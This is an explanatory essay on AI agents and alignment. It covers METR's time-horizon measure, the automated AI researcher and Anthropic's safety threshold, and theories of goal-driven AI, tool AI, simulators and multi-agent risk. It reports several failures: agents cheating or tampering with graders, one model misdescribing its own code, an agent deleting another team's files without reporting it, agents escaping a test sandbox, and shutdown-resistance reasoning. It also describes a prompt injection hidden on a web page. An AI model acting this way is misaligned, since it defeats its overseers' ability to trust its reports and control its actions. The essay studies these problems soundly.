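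Agents built from language models again have a user, who can now state a goal in ordinary words. To make a language model into an agent, a programmer puts it in a loop. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser. The model writes which tool to use, the software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next step.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra much as Maes described her agents, saying that people can "delegate" tasks to it such as filling in forms, updating customer records and testing software. Supervision has also become a research topic again. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and Astra never did.

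More independence isn't always better for an agent. Huxiu observes that the longer an agent can work alone, the more work a wrong assumption at the start can waste. It describes a comparison in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a site, while the newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter.

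### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, devised a numerical measure of progress toward the goal of an autonomous agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. (Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.) It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped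 curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, in METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. Huxiu gave the same two figures for GPT-6 Astra, but METR's data file had no entry for Astra when Metavert consulted it in October. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, with slope *k*, then the two horizons give *k*(ln 720 − ln 70) = ln 4, with both lengths in minutes. The slope is therefore about 0.59, which together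 with the 50 percent horizon determines the rest of the curve.

| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

For someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, the 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes matters more than the 50 percent horizon of 12 hours. Even at an 80 percent success rate, one task in five fails. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

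The trend made the measure famous. METR (2026), using a larger set of tasks that it released, found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and Metavert puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. A Google DeepMind engineer, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called the measure "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Forecasts based on it have sometimes been too cautious. In January, Cotra predicted that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

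### What the timed tasks leave out

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs to complete it. People often take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended, but METR rejects this reading, and agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. The horizon is also weak evidence of initiative, because somebody always hands the agent the task.

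METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check, but most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and dealings with other people. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could do. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it automatically. Huxiu mentions a small shop in San Francisco run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, granted leave too readily and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months.

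Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. By his calculation, projections based on METR's measure gave 80 percent horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He compared real work with an extrapolation rather than with METR's own measurements, and requests that nobody could have fulfilled may lower the companies' figures. Gaps that large are still hard to explain away, so a 12-hour horizon should not be taken to mean 12 hours of office work.

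The time-horizon estimates themselves have other problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The original task set also has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely, with only five that take people 16 hours or more. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these figures.

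METR tried to fill some of these gaps in November 2026 with a new set of tests, whose results appeared in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks were estimates.

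METR also added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to show how fast models are improving at them.

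### The automated AI researcher

METR chose the task of designing evaluations because it is part of an AI researcher's job. If agents could do the whole job, AI might speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which progress that would take many years at the current rate happens in months.

In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals for OpenAI, an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might fail completely. The goals have precise dates but define the systems only loosely. An intern is a role in an organisation, and interns' work ranges from tidying spreadsheets to writing papers. Faisal reports that in November 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models did worse on the work its own employees gave them than on the checkable tasks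 in METR's original set.

Progress towards an automated researcher can matter long before the machine is complete, and Anthropic is the best-studied case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

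The main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, that is 80 percent of the extra 0.9, so Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change.

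The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that research judgement will not slow the process. It is too early to assume this, because METR's own staff had just found no use for the evaluations that AI designed.

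### From endpoint to threshold

Anthropic included the automated researcher in its safety policy. The October 2024 version set a threshold at an AI that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or dramatically speed up AI development. If an AI reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to strengthen its security and argue explicitly that it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals. The threshold at issue in 2026 concerned speed, and Naam describes it as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress.

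Small differences in estimates of how much AI sped up research then began to matter. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

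When a safety policy sets a threshold, the company needs tests to tell whether its models have reached it. Anthropic's case in its February 2026 risk report relied on a set of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff used models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR organised its own work to match, combining its research on autonomous abilities with its research on the automation of AI development, and planned for the results to feed into companies' risk management (METR, 2025). Commercial interest could explain why a company tests how well its models write code, since customers pay for code. But the safety policy is a much better explanation of why a company closely tracks whether AI is accelerating its own research, or lets outsiders examine the question for eleven weeks.

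Focusing on full automation can also misdirect those tests. In reviewing the February report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The staff survey was also weak evidence, because it had few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report.

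Such a threshold does not cover harms unrelated to the speed of research. Huxiu cites a finding that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than expected. It also cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI heavily were more likely to be hiring, so the overall effect is unclear. If AI did keep young people out of work, or gradually eroded users' skills, that would not meet the threshold for automated research, so the threshold would not require safeguards against it.

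Developers have a reasonable case for singling out automated research. According to METR, they did so because the rapid progress it could bring could have enormous effects on national security and society. A sudden acceleration might also leave too little time to write new rules, whereas governments can respond to a slow change in employment as it unfolds. A company can also test a model before releasing it, but may not learn for years whether its users have lost a skill.

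This is a better reason to set a threshold for automated research than to set none for slower harms. Companies already know how often people use their products, and could promise to change an assistant if, say, a certain share of its users became dependent on it. The acceleration of research is also hard to measure. METR had to infer it from interviews, staffing figures and disputed benchmarks, much as a social scientist would study the effects of AI on work.

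## Alignment theory's picture of a single goal-driven system, and its rivals

Anthropic set its threshold for automated research partly out of concern that models might have misaligned goals. Long before anyone could build such models, theorists had explained why they might be dangerous. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke in Memphis at the first of the AGI conferences started by Goertzel's circle. He warned that even a robot built to play chess would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its designers were very careful (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, published transcript).

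The warning grew into a theory about one very capable machine with a fixed goal. Critics answered that people could build safer kinds of machine, and researchers have since asked whether many ordinary machines could be dangerous together.

### Five premises

The full theory has five premises:

1. The system has a goal for the future and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. It keeps that goal.
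3. The goal could be almost anything, however intelligent the system is.
4. The system searches so thoroughly for the best plan that it finds plans its designers never considered.
5. It is so much more powerful than everyone else that nobody can stop it.

Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one with goals, so his argument doesn't show that advanced AI must have them. It does give a reason to expect a system with goals to become more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, and a clever opponent could charge it for every trip. A theorem in economics shows that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and maximises the average utility it expects. Competition pushes an agent to fix only the weaknesses that others can already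 exploit, but Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for all its weaknesses in advance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious about this step in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent loses little by being inconsistent if it never meets such an opponent or refuses all bets, and removing every inconsistency takes effort.

The second premise largely follows from the first. An agent that loves books has a reason to protect that goal, because letting an arsonist persuade it to love burning books would work against what it wants now. Bostrom listed exceptions. For instance, an agent that wants others to trust it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises and let them verify the change.

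Bostrom called the third premise the orthogonality thesis. He defined intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island as its only goal. The thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build, although Bostrom thought a simple goal like this would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

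Bostrom also discussed a superintelligence with no serious rivals, but the Singularity Institute, a Californian charity, made the fifth premise central to its case for research. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised that case in 2012. He was a critic, but the institute's director had read a draft. On Karnofsky's account, the institute expected an AI far more intelligent than people to reshape the world according to its utility function. Humans would be unable to stop it, so somebody had to work out in advance how to give it a goal that people could live with.

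The charity renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and called its research programme "agent foundations". Its researchers asked how an ideal agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it could trust a more capable successor, and how to design an agent that would accept correction. They worked mainly with mathematical models of agents because they feared that methods fitted to existing programs would fail on much more capable ones.

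### From the premises to the problems

A system can resist shutdown without wishing to live. Suppose a chess robot is designed to win as many games as possible and expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on. Someone tries to unplug it, and it has a trick with a 5 percent chance of stopping them. Trying the trick yields 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 more wins on average, while doing nothing yields none, so the robot tries it.

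In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) wrote that such tendencies would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. The designers might, for example, subtract 100 points whenever the robot interferes with its plug. The trick is then worth 50 − 100 = −50, and the robot leaves the plug alone. But if the robot becomes more capable and finds a trick that works 20 percent of the time, that trick is worth 200 − 100 = 100, and the same penalty no longer deters it. This is why the fourth premise matters. Omohundro similarly expected a capable system to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve.

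The robot's goal must also extend into the future. If its only goal were to win the current game, it would have no reason to stay switched on after winning.

A system with almost any large goal has a reason to gather energy, materials and computing power. Bostrom thought even a small goal might not prevent this. Suppose a machine must make exactly 32 paperclips, scores 100 points if it succeeds, and calculates a 99 percent chance that it has. Each recount cuts the remaining chance of failure by nine-tenths, so the first adds 0.9 points to its expected score, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If there is no penalty for recounting, the machine never has a reason to stop, and it can always use more resources for counting. If it loses 0.1 points for each recount, it stops after the first.

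Values are hard to specify because a strong optimiser follows what its designers wrote, which may differ from what they meant. For example, a chess robot whose goal is to maximise a count of its wins stored in memory can increase the number without playing. Omohundro's remedy was to define the goal by what happens in the world, but that is much harder for a goal like human welfare than for chess.

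| Problem | Premise it depends on most | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown | The goal extends into the future | A task that ends before anyone needs to switch the system off |
| Resistance to a change of goal | The system judges the change by its present goal | A present goal that includes accepting correction |
| Unlimited resource-seeking | The system pursues even tiny gains | A cost for using resources, or rivals that already hold them |
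| Disaster from a small error in the specified values | Nobody can stop the system | A chance to notice the error and correct it |

A goal-driven system need not be dominant to have a reason to protect itself. A thousand chess robots of ordinary strength would each have the same reason to stop people from unplugging them. The idea of a single dominant system matters mainly because it explains why one error could be final and why Bostrom could imagine a machine colonising the universe. He acknowledged that agents with equally powerful rivals might not find it worthwhile to gather more resources, and that strategic questions among such agents were poorly understood.

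The theory has survived philosophical criticism fairly well, though with limits on its scope. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined four objections, including the view that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. He found none of them conclusive, but thought they justified some caution about the theory's predictions. Bostrom had already partly answered the moral objection by arguing that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty makes moral truths motivating.

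### Tools that only give advice

Karnofsky rejected the first premise. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't try to get the driver to take it. He described a tool as a program that uses the data it has to calculate which action would maximize some measure, then explains the result to a person. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, he argued, they can build a very intelligent tool that has no reason to deceive anyone.

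He thought this would be much safer than trying to give an agent the right goal. Even if a hundred of the most capable people checked a proof that an agent's goal was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from mistakes. People could try out a tool's advice in small steps, and could even use a tool to help design a safe agent.

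Karnofsky also complained that the institute had published practically nothing to explain why general AI would have to be an agent. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied that some of the complaints were correct and that the others were mistaken but had not yet been answered clearly in writing. He put the complaint about tools in the second group. This is some evidence that the institute had ruled out general AI that works as a tool without much public argument.

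One reply, *Tools want to become agents*, describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner controls. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most useful, so the best plan may be to let it act. Karnofsky's tool would only display this plan, but its owner might approve it without understanding the consequences.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern gave two broader reasons to expect agents. The first is economic. If a person takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. If the person takes up nine-tenths of the time, removing them makes the process ten times faster. The better the program becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Owners of high-speed trading programs, for example, can't wait for somebody to approve each trade.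 Gwern added that most people want the result rather than the advice, as when they use Google Maps to get somewhere.

Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A medical trial that assigns more patients to the treatments whose effects remain unclear can yield more information from the same number of patients. Similarly, a program that chooses its own data, or decides how long to think about each question, can outperform one that treats all data and questions alike. Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

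The economic argument is stronger than the argument from learning, which uses the word "agent" so broadly that it covers programs that only choose which parts of an image to examine. Such a program need not have any goal beyond the image, so its choices give no reason to fear that it will resist shutdown. The trivial proof compares systems only by ability, but a buyer might accept a slightly less capable system that was easier to check.

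Events have mostly supported Gwern's commercial forecast. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, states that laboratories are trying to make AI act as an agent because users want this and it makes business sense. Karnofsky's picture lasted longer than that suggests, since the first widely used language models answered questions and then waited. Many coding agents still ask permission before they run a command, which keeps part of his second step. RAND, an American research organisation, has also used the distinction in economic analysis, modelling a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", in which it can work independently and replicate itself.

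### Services instead of a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) replaced the single machine with a collection of services, an idea he called Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate, another might design engines, and a third might check the designs. Some would develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could do, without a central mind with its own plans.

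Drexler's main example was translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it turns one text into another and then finishes. It has no use for money, more hardware or its own survival. Drexler supported this point with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have the goal of completing a small, short task.

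The economists' theorem doesn't exclude such a system, because a program that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices. Its one choice is consistent with some utility function, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how it would behave in the wider world.

Drexler also questioned the fear of strong optimisation. Optimising a car for racing makes it worse at carrying passengers. Similarly, if developers reward a translation program for good translations and penalise it for every calculation, training should remove its capacity for unrelated planning. The penalty is essential, because without one Bostrom's paperclip machine would recount its paperclips forever, whereas a small penalty for recounting would soon stop it.

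On this view, AI could speed up its own development without any program rewriting itself. One service might suggest a better training method, another test it, and a third use it to build a new service. This is closer to what METR studied at Anthropic in 2026, where models helped the company's researchers work faster, than to Omohundro's robot modifying its own code.

Drexler was less accurate about how developers would build these services. He expected broad ability to come from combining specialised parts, but a single language model can now translate, write code and plan a holiday. It can also accept long, loosely defined tasks, which are harder to limit than a translation.

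Drexler objected to treating MIRI's picture as a description of all advanced AI, but he still expected people to want systems that plan and act in the world. He thought research on goal-driven agents could show how to give an agent a limited task, how to align agents whose tasks are less limited, and when a combination of design and task becomes dangerous. Even the fullest alternative to MIRI's picture therefore left a role for MIRI's kind of theory.

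### Systems that imitate

Language models raised a different doubt about the first premise. According to Scott Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, early alignment writers argued over three designs: an agent, which pursues a goal without further instruction; a genie, which carries out one order and waits; and an oracle, which answers questions. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that a language model such as GPT is none of these.

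A language model given the opening of a physics lecture continues as a physicist, and one given a villain's speech continues as the villain. janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to the things that obey them. The laws of physics have no goals, though they allow for tigers, which do, as well as rocks, which don't. Similarly, a language model can produce a character with a goal without having that goal itself.

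Omohundro's theory suggests looking for danger in the system's goals, while janus's suggests looking at which characters the model can produce and what makes one appear. The idea that a model produces characters also explains why the same model can sound cautious in one conversation and reckless in another, which would be odd for a machine with one fixed goal.

But if a model imitating a villain writes the next step of the villain's plan and software carries it out, the effect is the same whether or not the model has the villain's goals. Gwern had thought the risk that a tool might plan its way into dangerous behaviour was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent.

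Janus wrote *Simulators* shortly before ChatGPT's release, when models were trained mainly to predict text. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's coin-toss experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected words the model wrote in the user's part, which suggests that such training can influence more than one character's lines. *Simulators* therefore describes the origins of today's agents better than it describes everything they may become.

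### Harm without a single culprit

The theories of Omohundro, Karnofsky and janus all describe a single system. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues instead considered several interacting systems and sorted their failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents want compatible things but fail to fit their actions together, like two people who step the same way in a corridor. In conflict, they want different things and harm one another. In collusion, they cooperate at someone else's expense.

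Programs can collude without exchanging secret messages. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that economists have found pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. Each program may be doing what its owner asked, which is to earn more. An inspector who examined one program alone would see nothing wrong, because the harm falls on customers and depends on what the other programs do.

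Drexler had a more favourable view of groups. He argued that a customer who deals with several agents can ask one to criticise another's plan, an option that disappears if one treats the group as a single mind. He also thought people could prevent collusion by giving the agents different information and no memory of earlier dealings. That may work for a few systems that one organisation controls, but it is much harder to arrange among agents that belong to competing companies and meet on the open internet.

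Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture depends on people to make it and pass it on. These needs give ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI gradually takes over the work, institutions can neglect people with less harm to themselves, and those that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. The result could be a permanent loss of human control without any machine seizing power or disobeying an order.

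This argument is close to Brynjolfsson's worry that people who lose economic power also lose political power, but it extends to culture and the state. It also challenges Drexler, who accepted that speed would push people to hand over tactical decisions but expected them to keep strategic ones, for which they have time to weigh advice. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that many small handovers can weaken people before anyone makes a strategic choice.

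The argument is a scenario, so its strength depends on each step. AI that was loyal to ordinary people might help them organise, find out what governments were doing and defend their own interests. But loyalty to each user doesn't ensure this, because an assistant that helps a manager replace the staff is also doing what its user asked.

### A financial report by four agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind connect multi-agent risk with AGI by suggesting that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that have general ability together but not separately. Part of their reasoning is that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often prefer cheaper specialist models and software that sends each task to a suitable one.

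In one example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A coordinates the work. It asks Agent B, which can search, to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

Suppose a filing gives revenue in thousands of dollars, and Agent C passes on "40,000" without the unit. Agent D treats it as $40,000 instead of $40 million, and Agent A writes a fluent summary that describes the company as collapsing. The report is wrong even though no agent lied or pursued a forbidden goal. If each of the four agents does its part correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent and go unnoticed, the report is right only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴).

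Next suppose somebody hides an instruction to recommend the company's shares on a web page that Agent B retrieves. Developers may have trained Agent A to resist manipulation by a user, but this instruction reaches it through Agent B's search results. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to screen what they receive from one another, and want logs that investigators can use to trace a bad outcome to the decision that caused it.

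The example also shows that safety tests of single agents can miss what the agents can do together. An examiner who asked each agent separately to write the report would record four failures and conclude that the ability was absent. The same could happen with a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

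However, the agents in the example differ more in their tools than in their intelligence. A programmer could replace the group by giving one good model the search engine, the filings and permission to run code. The example shows that abilities can combine, but it is weak evidence that general intelligence will first arise this way.

### Do safeguards for one system carry over?

According to Tomašev and colleagues, most current safety and alignment methods assume a single powerful AI. They support this by listing methods rather than counting papers. Whether the assumption distorts research depends partly on how well those methods still work when there are many agents.

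| Safeguard | What it does for one agent | What it can miss in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Makes replies more helpful and less harmful | Messages between agents that no person judges |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Measure what the agent can do | Abilities that need several agents' skills or tools |
| An off-switch | Stops the agent | Work it has already passed to other agents |
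| Monitoring of written reasoning | May reveal a harmful plan | A plan whose steps are divided among agents |

Everything in the middle column remains necessary. Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market that an agent may enter only if it is aligned, resists attack and has a reliable off-switch. The market can fine a badly behaved agent, but a capable one might learn to stay just below the limit that triggers a fine, or take over the system that imposes it. Omohundro's argument about shutdown also applies to each member of a group. In one respect, groups make work on single models more valuable, because many agents may be copies of the same model, and fixing a fault in that model fixes it in every copy.

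These safeguards are not enough, because agents that serve their users perfectly can still make everyone worse off. Suppose two people each send an agent to book an appointment at a busy clinic. Each agent can check the clinic's website once a minute or constantly. Constant checking finds better appointments but slows the site for everybody. The table shows the value to one user.

| | The other agent checks once a minute | The other agent checks constantly |
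|---|---|---|
| **My agent checks once a minute** | 3 | 1 |
| **My agent checks constantly** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the other agent does, mine gets a better result by checking constantly. The other agent is in the same position, so both check constantly, and each user gets 2 when they could have had 3. More loyal agents would only make this outcome more certain.

Changing the rules can help. If the clinic charges a fee worth 1.5 for constant checking, the value of constant checking falls from 4 to 2.5 in one case and from 2 to 0.5 in the other. Checking once a minute is now better in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar small charges on dealings between agents, modelled on financial transaction taxes, though they warn that such charges have risks. They also suggest automatic pauses when activity rises suddenly, and deposits that an agent loses if it causes harm.

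Competition can also weaken existing safeguards. Safety checks take time and computing power, so an agent that runs them may lose customers to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. Human approval has a similar limit, since agents may act too often for anyone to check every action.

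Tomašev and colleagues think that a multi-agent system might be easier to govern than one AGI, because people can record messages and payments between agents even when they can't interpret what happens inside a model. This is plausible inside a market with a single operator that can set the rules and keep the records, but such a market doesn't help much with agents that never enter it.

The spread of agents since 2024 has strengthened both sides. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and in 2025 Google released Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. Such standards make it easier to combine agents from different developers, so the problems of the financial report become more common.

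Single agents have improved quickly too. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks, but by November 2026 the best models could manage week-long tasks. An agent that can do a week's work alone makes a patchwork less necessary, and it can do more damage if its goals are wrong.

The focus on one system has causes besides MIRI's theory. A company trains, tests and sells a particular model, and is responsible for that model's behaviour. The developers of human-feedback training, the first method on Tomašev and colleagues' list, would have had reason to judge one model at a time even without Omohundro's talk in Memphis.

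How well their methods carry over depends largely on who controls the agents. If the four agents behind the financial report are copies of one company's model, that company can retrain them all, test them together and read every message they exchange. If the agents belong to four companies, each company can make its own agent safer, but none can see every message or change the rules for the others.

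## Failures that were predicted from imagined systems

In 2008, Omohundro warned that a chess robot might resist being shut down, but no machine existed that could test the warning. Defenders of imagined endpoints can make this their best argument, because some failures appear only in capable systems. Researchers who wait to observe those failures start late, and a few may be too harmful to learn about by letting them happen. On this view, imagining advanced systems gave safety researchers a head start of several years.

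Checking this claim requires dated predictions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five ways in which badly designed AI could cause accidents, and these can now be compared with ten years of later events.

### The list of 2016

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrates each problem it describes with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, at a time when the most impressive AI programs played Atari games and Go.

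| Problem | The cleaning robot | Closest later failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | An agent clearing disk space deletes a file that another team needs |
| Reward hacking | Closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | Agents tamper with the software that scores them |
| Scalable oversight | Must satisfy people who rarely have time to inspect its work | A model misdescribes its own code, and a quick check misses it |
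| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | No close match among language-model agents |
| Distributional shift | Uses its office habits in a factory | Agents that rarely cheat alone usually cheat after seeing a teammate do so |

Side effects arise because a goal that mentions one thing implies indifference to everything else. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a store of software files shared by several teams. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is the same failure as in the vase example.

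Oversight is hard because careful judgement takes a lot of time and effort. The robot's designers want to know how happy a user would be after hours of inspection, but in training they can usually make only a quick check, such as whether any dirt is visible. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice describes running into this problem while testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. After an automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them, found the model's explanations convincing and suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code.

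Safe exploration concerns damage that a system does while it learns by trial and error. Language models learn mostly from text and simulated tasks, so they have few chances to break anything real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they were taking a cybersecurity test, not learning. The match for distributional shift, a change in conditions between training and use, is also loose, and comes from experiments on groups of agents.

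Amodei and colleagues noted that researchers had already written a great deal about safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less about side effects and reward hacking. Later events best fit the two less-studied problems, which is good evidence for the defence of reasoning from imagined systems. Amodei and colleagues suggested that these problems had been neglected because an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. Researchers who studied only the programs of 2016 therefore had little reason to look for such failures.

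The evidence gives less support to the grander endpoints. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for discussing accidents and could become too speculative. They borrowed wireheading, in which a machine seizes control of its own reward, from theorists. But they also used cases that engineers had already seen, such as a circuit evolved in a computer experiment that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. They showed foresight in expecting such oddities to become a general problem as agents improved.

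### From a racing boat to agents that cheat

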